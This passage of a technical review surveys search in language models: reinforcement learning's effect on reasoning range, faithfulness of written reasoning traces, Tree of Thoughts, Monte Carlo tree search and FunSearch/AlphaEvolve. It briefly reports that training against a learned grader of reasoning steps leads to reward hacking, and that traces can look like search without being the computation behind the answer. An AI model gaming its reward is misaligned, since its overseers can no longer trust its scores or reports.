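Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than their base models with one attempt at mathematics, programming and visual problems, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead of its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, accuracy with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while the share solved within 256 attempts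 fell.

Lucky guesses could explain such a result, since a model that tries hundreds of times may reach the right number through bad reasoning. The researchers therefore read the base model's reasoning on 25 very hard questions from a set of school mathematics problems, all of which it had answered correctly. For 24 of them, at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. Programming results show the same pattern, and it is hard to pass a set of tests by guessing. Yue and colleagues also report that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems.

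One study concludes that reinforcement learning made the models select good reasoning more reliably but did not add new kinds of reasoning. Training on a stronger model's written reasoning did increase the range of problems a model could solve.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the replies. One group trained for much longer, with periodic resets and controls on how far the model could drift, and reported solutions that sampling the base model didn't reach. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. Another group gave extra reward to correct but improbable answers, and the trained model then solved more theorem-proving problems over many attempts. A third counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, which often made the benefit of reinforcement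 learning look larger. But when Tu and colleagues repeated several well-known comparisons under matched conditions, some of the reported gains shrank or disappeared, so they treat claims of better reasoning as provisional.

Some of the lost range may consist of solutions that models can still produce but no longer produce by default. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) studies models trained on a mixture of straightforward solutions and solutions full of second thoughts. When a response opens with "Okay" or "Alright", these models tend to backtrack, write more and do better at mathematics. Varying the opening words recovers some of the lost range.

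The evidence favours selection for the training runs that Yue and colleagues studied, but it doesn't support a general limit, and they left open whether much more training would change the result. The distinction between selection and new ability also matters less as problems get harder. If training raises a model's chance of finding a proof from one in a billion to one in ten, the ability is new in practice, even though the base model could already have found the proof. For retargeting, I put more weight on the narrowing itself, since a new goal may need steps that the trained model no longer proposes.

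### How systematic the written search is

A trace can contain proposals, checks and backtracking and still be a poor search. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) calls an exploration systematic if it makes only legal moves, reaches a goal and contains no unnecessary positions. Under this definition, a search can visit a dead end once to rule it out, but not again.

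They show why a wandering search can look good on easy problems. Picture a tree in which every point has two branches, with m solutions at depth d. At each level, a solver keeps the branch it needs with probability q and otherwise forgets about it. If the solutions are treated as independent, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

With q = 0.9 and 10 solutions, this is 99% at depth 10, 38% at depth 30 and 6% at depth 50. Someone who tested the solver only on shallow problems would think it was nearly perfect.

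Lu and colleagues then gave models eight tasks with known procedures and required them to write in a fixed format that a program could check. They found that models skipped parts of the search space, returned to the wrong position and worked from outdated information. In one case, a model alternated between two failed attempts about 90 times, until it ran out of tokens. For the main measurement, models had to list every distinct ordering of a set of items, a few of them identical. All six models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, found a smaller share of the orderings as the number of orderings grew, and this share fell sooner for the smaller models.

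Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones plan much better, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on the planning problems described earlier show. That test checked only the finished plans, so we can't tell from it whether the newer models search more systematically or need to search less.

More backtracking doesn't necessarily mean better search. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) analyses 6,000 traces from the open model Qwen3-8B on 60 AIME problems. Traces with wrong answers contained more revision, and more of it came in bursts late in the text. The same difference appeared in 11 other combinations of model and problem set. A rule that stopped traces based on the text so far did better than fixed length limits of 2,000 to 8,000 words. Hard problems could cause both the errors and the revisions, but the result is still evidence against treating every "wait" as a correction.

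### Wrong traces and right answers

A more basic doubt is whether the text produces the answer. Reasoning in ordinary language can't be tested exactly for validity, so in *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) used mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. They trained models with half a billion parameters from scratch on step-by-step records of A* searches, each followed by the shortest path. Each line of a record gives a square's coordinates, the distance travelled to it and the estimated distance left. A program can replay these lines and find any that A* couldn't have produced.

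Models trained on correct workings did much better than models trained on paths alone, but they often wrote invalid workings followed by a correct path. The researchers then swapped the workings between mazes, so that each maze kept its own correct path but was paired with an A* search of a different maze. Models trained on these corrupted examples did about as well as those trained on correct workings, and did better on kinds of maze not in the training data.

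Reinforcement learning on the final path then raised accuracy but did not consistently make the workings more valid, and sometimes made them less valid. *Position* (2025) calls this unsurprising because the reward doesn't depend on the workings. The length of the workings was also only weakly related to how much search a maze required.

The search for the right path can't have taken place in a trace from a different maze, so the network must have found the path in its activations. The extra tokens may still have helped, since each one gives the network another pass to compute. The result shows that a trace can improve answers without being the search it appears to be.

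A written search can still be part of how a model finds its answer. In Stream of Search, a puzzle counts as solved only if the correct steps appear in the search itself, and the model made invalid moves in 0.8% of the positions it explored. In the maze experiment, the model gives the path after its workings, so the path can be correct regardless of what the workings say. Long reasoning about an unfamiliar problem probably falls between these cases, with some of the work done in the text and some in the activations.

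### Solving without writing

A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can carry out in one pass. Ran-Milo and colleagues show that, under a widely believed conjecture about computational complexity, no network of fixed depth can solve their chain task in one step for all chain lengths. Allowing a fixed number of written steps doesn't help either, because a long enough chain will need more.

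Written reasoning can make a large difference in practice. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) report that on three tasks, one of them calendar arithmetic, the open model Qwen3-4B was right less than 20% of the time without written reasoning and more than 90% of the time with it. They had chosen the tasks because of this gap. They also cite earlier work in which models learned to maintain their performance with rows of meaningless dots in place of reasoning, so a model can depend on the extra passes even when the text is meaningless.

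Some systems drop the words altogether. Coconut, a method from 2024, feeds a vector from the network's last layer back in as the next input, where an ordinary model would write a token and read it. Another design sends its vectors repeatedly through the same layers before it writes anything. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied a model of the second kind, Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters. If h₀ is the vector after the first layers and R is the repeated block, then

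h_i = R(h_{i−1})

and the final layers can turn any h_i into a prediction. Huginn's training used varying numbers of repetitions, so each of these predictions is the answer it would really give if it stopped there.

Cui and Ye tracked Huginn through 30 repetitions on 260 four-choice questions. When asked what starfish are classified as, it first spread its probability over the options, then favoured "fish" and finally moved to "echinoderm". In 32% of cases, it held one answer for at least three repetitions before switching to another. In 72% of these switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, and in 52% the new answer was correct. Accuracy was higher in cases with a switch than in those without. When a question had no correct option, the model stayed undecided to the end.

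Cui and Ye call this search, which seems to overstate the evidence. The question supplies all four candidates, so the model doesn't have to propose any, and a process that only accumulated evidence could also favour one option early and another later. The experiment does show that the model can revise its answer without writing out the change. Readers of the final answer would see only "echinoderm", but researchers could follow the change because Huginn's design lets them decode every repetition, which may not be possible with other designs.

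### What the prompt controls

In the Countdown search, the prompt supplies the starting numbers and the target. If the target were 42 instead of 18, the legal steps would be the same, and the search could go back to 30 and 12 and add them. The weights determine almost everything else, including which steps the model writes first, how it evaluates an unfinished position and when it abandons a branch. Changing the target works because the model learned to do this with many different targets. A request for the solution with the smallest intermediate numbers would probably fail, because every search in the model's training data stopped at the first match.

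Large language models accept far more varied goals, but the division between goal and method is similar. The prompt specifies what would count as an answer, and training has shaped most of how the model looks for one. A user can also change the method by asking for three approaches before an answer, and someone who controls the first words of the response can make backtracking more likely. Training on outcomes can make a model less likely to follow such requests, even when it still solves the problem.

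The chain of thought can also repeat the target. The Countdown text repeats the number 18 beside each position, and longer reasoning often restates the task in the model's own words. Later steps can draw on these copies as well as on the prompt. If the model miscopies the target, or keeps working on a subgoal that is no longer useful, the search can go wrong even though the prompt is correct. Redirecting a search halfway through would probably require changing the copies too, and in a model like the one trained on swapped mazes, even that might not affect the route.

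## Tree search in which the model grades its own steps

In a chain-of-thought, the model has to keep track of its own search. In Tree of Thoughts, a method from 2023, an ordinary program does this instead, while the model proposes the steps and judges how promising they are. The method treats each partial solution as a state, which consists of the problem and the steps so far. The states form a tree because several different steps can follow from each one.

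1. The program puts a state into a proposal prompt, and the model lists possible next steps.
2. The program puts each resulting state into an evaluator prompt, and the model grades its chances of leading to a solution.
3. The program keeps the few states with the best grades and discards the rest.
4. It repeats the process on the states it kept, until one of them solves the problem or the search reaches a depth limit.

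Another version follows one branch at a time and goes back to an earlier state when the grades get too low. The program stores that state exactly, whereas a model backtracking within one written trace has to copy it out again.

### Making 24, then making 36

The Game of 24 is a version of Countdown with four numbers, each used once, and a target of 24. Suppose the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13. A good first step is 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13. Then 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24.

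The evaluator prompt has the model judge whether the remaining numbers can reach 24 and gives some graded examples. The pair 10 and 14 is "sure", because they add up to 24, and the pair 11 and 12 is "impossible". The numbers 5, 7 and 8 are "likely", because a few quick attempts come close. In one implementation, the program has the model grade each state three times, counts "sure" as 20, "likely" as 1 and "impossible" as 0.1, and adds up the results. It then keeps the five states with the highest totals.

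Changing the target to 36, the sum of the four numbers, would take only small edits. The proposal prompt could stay the same, because it only shows how to list legal steps and doesn't include 24. The evaluator prompt would need a new question and new examples, since 10 and 14 can't make 36. The prompts for writing out and checking the final equation would also need new examples, because theirs end in 24, and the program's stopping test would have to check for 36.

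The new target changes which first steps are worth keeping.

| First step | Numbers left | Way to reach 24 | Way to reach 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | 6 × (13 − 9) | None |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | 4 × (9 − 3) | None |
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | 4 × (10 − 4) | 4 × 10 − 4 |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | None | 10 + 13 + 13 |

All three routes to 24 in the table end in 4 × 6. A model trained on many of these puzzles has probably learned to look for that product, which doesn't help with 36. The obvious replacement, 4 × 9, fails here. Both numbers are in the starting set, but the player would still have to use 10 and 13, and no way of doing so gets back to 36. The model's estimates of which numbers are too small or too large also need to change. As with Stockfish and its pawns, some of the learned estimates stop being useful.

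In the original experiments, GPT-4 solved 4% of Game of 24 puzzles with ordinary chain-of-thought and 74% with Tree of Thoughts. More recently, *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) reported that Qwen3-30B, an open reasoning model, solves 95.0% without a tree. A short program can also solve each puzzle without a language model by trying every possible sequence of steps (at most 3,888).

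### Predicting where a step leads

In arithmetic, it is easy to see what a step does, but in other problems the model may also have to predict the situation a step would create. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Reasoning via Planning (RAP), in which the model that proposes and grades the steps also makes these predictions. In a block-stacking problem, for example, the model reads the current arrangement and an action such as picking up the orange block, then writes out the new arrangement.

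RAP can grade a step by the probability the model assigned to the action when proposing it, or by how often repeated predictions of the next state agree. It can also ask the model whether the step is correct and use the probability of the answer "Yes" as the grade. For block-stacking, Hao and colleagues combined the action's probability with a count of the goal conditions that the predicted arrangement meets.

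With LLaMA-33B, an early open model, RAP solved an average of 64% of block-stacking problems that take two, four or six steps, while chain-of-thought almost always failed. This is weak evidence that self-grading works, because the rules of the domain supplied the model with the list of legal actions, and the goal count is a comparison that doesn't depend on the model's evaluation of its own work.

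### Choosing which branch to grow

Keeping the best five states at each level means that one bad grade can remove the right path for good. RAP uses Monte Carlo tree search instead, which starts again from the top in every round and keeps revising its estimates. At each state s it picks the action a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + w · √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

Here Q(s, a) is the current estimate of the reward from taking action a in state s. N(s) is the number of times the search has visited s, and N(s, a) is the number of times it has taken a from s. The square root is large for actions the search has rarely tried, and the weight w sets how strongly the search favors them.

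Suppose the search has visited a state 20 times. It took one action 15 times, with an average reward of 0.7, and another action 5 times, with an average of 0.5. If w is 1, the two actions score 1.15 and 1.27, so the search next tries the action with the lower average. If w is 0.5, they score 0.92 and 0.89, so it tries the one with the higher average.

Each round has four phases. The search follows the formula down the tree until it reaches a state with no branches (selection). The model proposes several actions there and predicts the state that each would produce (expansion). The search then continues down a single path to an end point, taking the action with the highest immediate reward at each step (simulation). The program then uses the rewards along the path to update Q for every action on it (back-propagation). After the last round, the program can return the path with the highest reward.

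The goal enters the formula only through Q, so someone can retarget the search by changing how the program computes rewards. If they do so partway through the search, they also have to throw away the visit counts, because those reflect where the search went under the old rewards.

### Grading after the result is in

If the model predicts a state wrongly, everything below that state in the tree is wrong too. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) replaces the predictions with real feedback. Its program carries out each proposed action, such as a click on a web page, and adds the result to the state. The model gives its grade only after seeing that result. The program combines the grade with a self-consistency score, based on how much the model's samples agree. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short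 reflection on what went wrong, and the program adds it to later prompts.

With GPT-3.5, the method raised the average score on WebShop, a simulated online shop, by 22.1 points to 75.9. With GPT-4, it solved 92.7% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark. But feedback from the environment wasn't enough without changes to the search. On questions that require combining facts from several articles, a simple combination of earlier methods did no better than reasoning without feedback, even though the environment could reveal the correct answer.

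A tree search must also be able to return to earlier states. This is easy when the task involves only text, because the program can paste the earlier text back into the prompt. Zhou and colleagues limited themselves to tasks where earlier states can be restored. If an agent has sent an email or bought a plane ticket, restoring the text doesn't undo the action, so the agent can't explore the alternative that way.

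### Why the grades are unreliable

Hao and colleagues justify self-evaluation by arguing that a mistake can be easier to recognise than to avoid. This is plausible for finished answers. Anyone can check that (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) is 24, even if they couldn't have found it. Unfinished states are harder to judge. After the first step, 10 − 4 = 6, deciding whether 6, 9 and 13 can reach 24 means solving the rest of the puzzle. The evaluator has to grade every state quickly, so its grades are rough guesses.

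In one run, the model had to make 24 from the numbers 4, 5, 6 and 10. At one step it had 6, 9 and 10 left and had to grade whether they could still make 24. It tried two combinations, got 25 and 36, and graded the state "likely", although no combination of these numbers makes 24. If the target had been 36, the second combination would have been a solution. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) concludes that larger models excel at generating steps rather than at telling good ones from bad.

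Such errors can do more harm in a wider search. Suppose a state that leads to a solution is ranked against dead ends, and the evaluator wrongly gives 5% of dead ends its top grade. With 20 dead ends, about one will get the top grade, and the good state will probably still be among the five that the program keeps. With 200, about ten will get it, and they can fill all five places. Asking for each grade three times reduces random errors, but it doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time.

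Researchers can train a separate model to grade reasoning steps instead of having the model grade its own. According to the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), this requires expensive human labels, and attempts to automate labelling succeed only in narrow areas such as mathematics. The survey lists reward quality and the amount of computation required as the two main obstacles to tree search.

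### What the tree costs

A tree search may use up its token budget before it produces an answer. Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, ran a method based on Monte Carlo tree search with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 500 mathematics problems. With about 3,000 tokens per problem, it failed to complete a candidate answer for 74% of them. With 10,000 tokens, it still had no answer for 31%. The search uses its early rounds to collect enough results to make its estimates useful, and deeper problems need more of these rounds.

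Much of the branching also seems unnecessary. *Chain-in-Tree* (Li, 2025) adds a check for whether a step needs alternatives, and the search continues along one line if it doesn't. On two sets of mathematics problems, this cut the tokens, model calls and running time of Tree of Thoughts, RAP and a related method by 75 to 85%, often with little or no loss of accuracy. Another survey, *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025), notes that tree searches can use a lot of computation on questions as simple as 3 − 2, and that Tree of Thoughts and RAP sometimes do worse than ordinary chain-of-thought.

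Allocating the search budget better can help. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) uses sequential halving, which divides the budget into rounds and drops the weaker half of the candidates after each round. With this and a different way of sampling candidates, accuracy on school-level word problems rose as the budget grew.

### When nobody can list the possible steps

The Game of 24 has at most 36 first steps, so a model can list most of the useful ones. A proof or an essay has too many possible next sentences to list, so the program has to sample a few from the model. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) observes that these samples often differ mainly in wording. When that happens, adding branches to the tree gives the search few real alternatives.

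Merging similar branches can make a search less accurate. Mahila and colleagues also tested a method that scores how similar neighbouring steps are in meaning and merges those above a fixed threshold, permanently discarding one step's unexplored continuations. With a 3-billion-parameter model on school-level word problems, the search ran out of branches on nearly every problem. Its accuracy was 23.7%, compared with 28.4% for the method that doesn't merge. Smaller models may represent different ideas in more similar ways, so a threshold that suits a large model can be too low for a small one.

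Misaki, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Wider or Deeper?*, took the opposite approach and let the number of branches grow without limit. Each state in their tree is a complete answer. At every state, the program can either generate a new answer or go deeper by refining an existing one. To choose, it keeps a probability distribution over the score each option would produce, draws one value at random from each distribution and takes the option with the highest draw. An option with few results has a wide distribution, so the program still chooses it sometimes.

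With the same number of model calls, this method did better than repeated sampling and standard Monte Carlo tree search on programming and machine-learning tasks. But its scores came from outside the model, for example from running candidate programs on public tests. The results therefore support adaptive branching but don't show that a model can guide such a search with its own grades.

### DeepSeek's attempt to train with tree search

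Programs such as AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by training on the results of their own tree searches. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's original report on its reasoning model, lists trying the same with a language model among its unsuccessful attempts. The developers prompted the model to tag each reasoning step so that a search could branch between steps. They guided the search with a value model, which was trained to score partial answers. They then trained both models on the resulting answers and repeated the cycle.

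The method failed to scale for two reasons. First, the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, whereas a chess position has a limited number of legal moves. Second, the value model guides every step, so its errors affect everything the search produces, and a good value model for partial reasoning is hard to train. The report concludes that tree search can improve answers at run time if a good value model already exists, but remains difficult to use for repeated self-improvement. It also warns that training a model against a learned grader of reasoning steps leads to reward hacking, a form of specification gaming.

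Later work suggests that the failure was specific to DeepSeek's set-up. *DeepSearch* (2025) built tree search into reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 62.95% on mathematics benchmarks, the best result for its size at the time, and training took 5.7 times fewer GPU hours. Having a reliable check on the final answer probably made this easier than it would have been with a value model's judgement.

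### Does a tree still help a reasoning model?

A reasoning model already tries alternatives and backtracks in its own text, so a tree search around it may repeat that work. Bhat and colleagues compared several ways of using extra tokens with Qwen3-30B. In best-of-N, the model writes N separate answers and then, prompted as a critic, picks one. Their Tree of Thoughts kept two states at a time and went up to eight steps deep. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

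| Method | Tokens, relative to the model alone | Game of 24 | Mazes | Logic puzzles | Verified programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 1 | 95.0 | 88.5 | 95.5 | 56.1 |
| Best of 2 | About 2 | 97.4 | 88.5 | 98.5 | 57.1 |
| Best of 4 | About 4 | 97.4 | 88.6 | 99.3 | 56.6 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 7 to 17 | 95.0 | 90.3 | 17.2 | 51.9 |

The tree search used more tokens than best-of-4 but beat it only on the mazes. Its performance collapsed on the logic puzzles, perhaps because a puzzle with many interlocking clues doesn't divide neatly into eight short steps. Bhat and colleagues used the tree search as a baseline for their own method and gave it the same settings on every task. A carefully tuned version would probably do better, but it would have to do much better to justify the extra tokens.

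The paper's own method has the model write a single chain of reasoning while programs check its intermediate results. It used about a third more tokens than the model alone and reached 97.7% on the mazes and 71.6% on the programming tasks. For this model, reliable feedback helped far more than extra branches.

A reasoning model can still benefit from help in choosing its direction. In *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search*, Ling, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a larger model write only the first token of each step, such as "Wait" or "So", and a smaller model write the rest. The larger model wrote 2.9% of the text, and average accuracy rose by 6.2%. They then built a search over these opening tokens. Two small trained components score each option, one by imitating the larger model's choices and the other by predicting how close the solution is to completion. For models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters,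 the search raised accuracy by 4.0 and 3.5 percentage points and shortened the reasoning by about 22%.

Wrappers can therefore still help reasoning models, but the gains come mainly from information the model lacks, such as a program's checks or a larger model's guidance on which direction to take. Tree search guided only by the model's own grades is now usually a poor use of tokens, at least for models of this size. The components in Ling and colleagues' search are also harder to retarget than an evaluator prompt, because they learned what a promising step looks like from training data and a new kind of goal might require retraining them.

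### What the evaluator prompt can redirect

The evaluator prompt affects which proposed steps the search keeps, so it can redirect the search only towards steps that the model proposes. This is hardly a limitation in the Game of 24, because the proposal prompt doesn't mention the target and the steps useful for reaching 36 instead of 24 are already on the list. But if a harder problem needs a step that the model proposes only 1% of the time, eight independent proposals will include it about 8% of the time, and changing the evaluator prompt can't raise that rate.

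In open-ended tasks, the proposal prompt usually has to state the goal too, because there are too many possible steps to propose them blindly. Changing only the evaluator prompt therefore leaves the old goal in the proposal prompt. If the proposal prompt specifies a persuasive essay about nuclear power and the new evaluator prompt specifies balance, the program will return the least one-sided of several persuasive essays.

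Changing the evaluator prompt also doesn't make the model good at judging the new goal. The model may correctly identify 36 as the new target and still grade states badly, because it has had less training with that number. A goal such as "find the most original proof" is easy to put into a prompt, but the model may have no reliable way to tell whether a half-finished proof will meet it.

When the same model proposes and grades steps, its proposals and grades are likely to share mistakes. If the model wrongly believes that a theorem applies, it may propose using the theorem and then approve the step. RAP's grade based on an action's probability has this problem by design, because it favors actions the model was already likely to take. Using a different model as the evaluator could reduce the problem, although models trained on similar text may still share some mistakes.

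## Evolutionary search steered by a verifier

A verifier grades candidate programs by running them, so it doesn't share the language model's mistakes, although it can have flaws of its own. Evolutionary search keeps a database of programs and their scores. In each round, ordinary code selects a few programs, favouring high scorers, and puts them into a prompt. The model writes a new version, the verifier runs and scores it, and the code saves it if it is valid. The search can repeat this loop for thousands or millions of rounds, normally without changing the model's weights.

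Every candidate in this loop is complete, so the verifier measures an actual result. In a tree search, by contrast, the evaluator often has to estimate the result of an unfinished attempt.

### FunSearch and the cap set problem

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system whose best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 or 2 in which no three different vectors add up to zero modulo 3, meaning that multiples of 3 count as 0. For example, it can't contain (0,0), (0,1) and (0,2) together, because their sum is (0,3). The largest cap set in two dimensions has four vectors. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 vectors to choose from, far too many for a program to try every combination.

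For FunSearch, the researchers wrote a skeleton, a fixed program that builds the set by repeatedly adding the highest-priority vector that doesn't break the rule. The model rewrites only the function that assigns the priorities, and the score is the size of the finished set. If all priorities are equal and the skeleton takes the vectors in numerical order, it ends up with the 256 vectors that contain only 0s and 1s, so a larger set requires priorities that produce a better order.

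Each round works as follows.

1. The code picks one of several islands, which are populations that evolve separately, and draws two programs from it.
2. It puts them into the prompt as versions 0 and 1 of the priority function, with the better one second, and adds an empty heading for version 2.
3. The model, a code-writing model called Codey, completes version 2.
4. The verifier runs the new function in the skeleton. The code discards it if it fails or takes too long, and otherwise saves it to the same island with its score.

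To choose programs, the code groups those with identical scores on every input and picks group i with probability

P_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

where s_i is the group's score and T controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. With two groups one point apart, the better one gets 73% of the draws if T is 1 and 98% if T is 0.25. Within a group, shorter programs have better odds. Every four hours, the code empties the weaker half of the islands and restarts each from the best program on a surviving island, which ends runs that are stuck.

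FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs found it, and the results took on the order of a million samples from the model. A short program can easily confirm that no three of the set's vectors add up to zero.

People could also learn from the code. On the related problem of finding a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with dimension, FunSearch first raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed that the function behind this result treated certain groups of coordinates alike. They restricted the search to sets with that symmetry, and the bound rose to 2.2202.

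### AlphaEvolve and matrix multiplication

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, keeps the same loop but relaxes most of its restrictions. According to *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can evolve whole files of several hundred lines in any language. It uses stronger models, at first a mix of Gemini 2.0 Flash for quantity and Gemini 2.0 Pro for quality, and needs only thousands of samples, where FunSearch used millions. The user marks which blocks of code may change, and the model writes edits to them. Its prompt can include research papers, earlier programs and their scores. The verifier can report several scores at once, and it can run quick tests first to discard weak programs before the slower tests.

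AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and applying a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. The saving grows with matrix size, because a program can divide large matrices into blocks and apply the scheme recursively.

Here too, AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for schemes rather than writing the scheme directly. It started from a standard numerical optimiser. The verifier ran each version on several matrix sizes from many random starting points. For each size, it recorded the fewest multiplications reached and the share of starts that reached that number. The second measure rewards a version that finds the same scheme more reliably, so the search can make progress even when it doesn't reduce the number of multiplications. The verifier also rounded every number in a scheme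 to the nearest integer or half-integer before checking it, because an approximately correct scheme can't be used as an exact algorithm. The successful optimiser came from 15 successive changes, including added noise and a new loss function. Across all sizes, AlphaEvolve improved 14 records.

### The test on 67 problems

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), including Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems and improved on it for several. Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average.

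The experiments mainly used search mode, in which each evolved program is a search procedure that gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far. One slow call to the model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates. In the other mode, generalizer mode, the program has to give a construction for any size of the problem, and the verifier tests it on many sizes. This mode produced new constructions of Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, over finite fields. In one case, a second AI system proved the construction correct and a third turned the proof into one that a computer could check.

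AlphaEvolve also fell short on several problems. For the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, mathematicians know the exact constant, about 1.5675, but AlphaEvolve's examples reached only 1.5080 in search mode and, with extra hints, about 1.533 in generalizer mode. For an uncertainty principle in Fourier analysis, where lower is better, it reached 0.3216, while unpublished human work had reached 0.3102. On a problem about closed curves, it found the circle but missed a family of ovals that do equally well. Its polynomials with coefficients of 1 and −1 were comparable to earlier results up to about degree 40 and then got worse. It also found no counterexamples to several conjectures, which is hard to interpret because there may be none.

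Some of AlphaEvolve's records have since been beaten. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, tested TTT-Discover, which also trains the model while it searches. The table includes Erdős's minimum overlap problem, which asks how to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal halves so that no difference between a number in one half and a number in the other occurs too often. The autocorrelation problems concern how a function overlaps with a mirrored and shifted copy of itself.

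| Problem | Best human result | AlphaEvolve | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50317 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9591 |

AlphaEvolve thus lost the first two records and kept the third. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

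### Changing the scoring function

The same loop can be applied to problems other than cap sets and matrices. FunSearch also worked on bin packing, where the goal is to fit items of different sizes into as few bins as possible, placing each item as it arrives. Switching to this problem meant replacing the verifier, the skeleton and the starting function, while the model and the rest of the loop stayed the same. In one test with 100,000 items, the evolved rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while the common rule of choosing the fullest bin with enough room used 3.79% more.

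*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a similar change of target, to code that computes on encrypted data using Google's chips. People supplied new instructions, a new example program and a new evaluator. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve has also contributed to health and sustainability research.

Georgiev and colleagues came closer than any of these cases to changing only the score. They first had AlphaEvolve slide thin triangles along a line to minimize the area they covered together. In another experiment, it arranged the same triangles to do well on a different measure, which also depends on how much each pair overlaps. It beat a classical construction on both measures.

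A new scoring function immediately changes which programs are selected, but it affects the model's proposals only through the prompt. As different programs start to score well, they appear in the prompt as examples, and the model builds on them. The problem description and the model's training also influence the proposals, and several of the 67 problems show how much.

In one experiment, the problem was to prove a lower bound related to how common prime numbers are, but the prompt mentioned only a hidden scoring function that had something to do with number theory. It also instructed the model to look at the best function so far and guess the general form of the solution. The model identified the Möbius function, a standard tool in the study of primes, as important, and the search reached a score of 0.938. The scores and a vague hint were therefore enough to steer the search in the right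 direction, but the result fell well short of the 0.9926 that a method of the same kind gives.

The researchers also varied the hints while keeping the goal the same. For one kind of set over a field with q elements, where smaller sets are better, AlphaEvolve initially found only sets of size q² − O(q log q). The researchers then stated in the prompt that a size of about q² − q^{3/2} was possible, without explaining how. The search immediately found sets of size q² − c·q^{3/2} for a small constant c, and eventually matched the known size. On another problem, AlphaEvolve couldn't beat the existing bound of 2.6571 until the researchers supplied code for a classical construction. It then reached 2.6390.

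Training can also contribute more to a result than the search does. For the Hausdorff–Young inequality, the best function is the Gaussian, or bell curve. AlphaEvolve proposed it within two rounds, apparently because the model recognised the formula being scored. The underlying models didn't seem to make a similar connection for the Hardy–Littlewood inequality, where the search fell short. The model's proposals can therefore suit one scoring function much better than another, even when both are equally easy to install.

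*Where to Search* (Song, 2025) represents this limit as a graph, with an arrow from one candidate to another wherever the model has some chance of turning the first into the second. A verifier can favour some paths through the graph, but it can't add an arrow. Long searches do make rare arrows usable. An improvement the model proposes once in 10,000 attempts will almost never appear among the eight proposals of a small tree search. In a million samples it will appear about 100 times, and once it scores highly, later prompts will start from it.

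If someone changes the goal during a run, the program also has to rescore every old candidate in the database, and the population may contain few good starting points for the new goal. In Song's experiment on fitting formulas to data, only about 2% of the candidates lay on loops, so the search rarely returned to a formula it had left. Restarting from a simple program may then work better than continuing. But an evolved search procedure that calls the scoring function as it runs may need no rewriting, just as a planning heuristic that takes the destination as an input needs none when the destination changes.

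Writing down the new goal can be the slow part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. Preparation for the 67 problems took only a few hours, but most of those already came with a quantity to maximise or minimise.

### Removing parts of the loop

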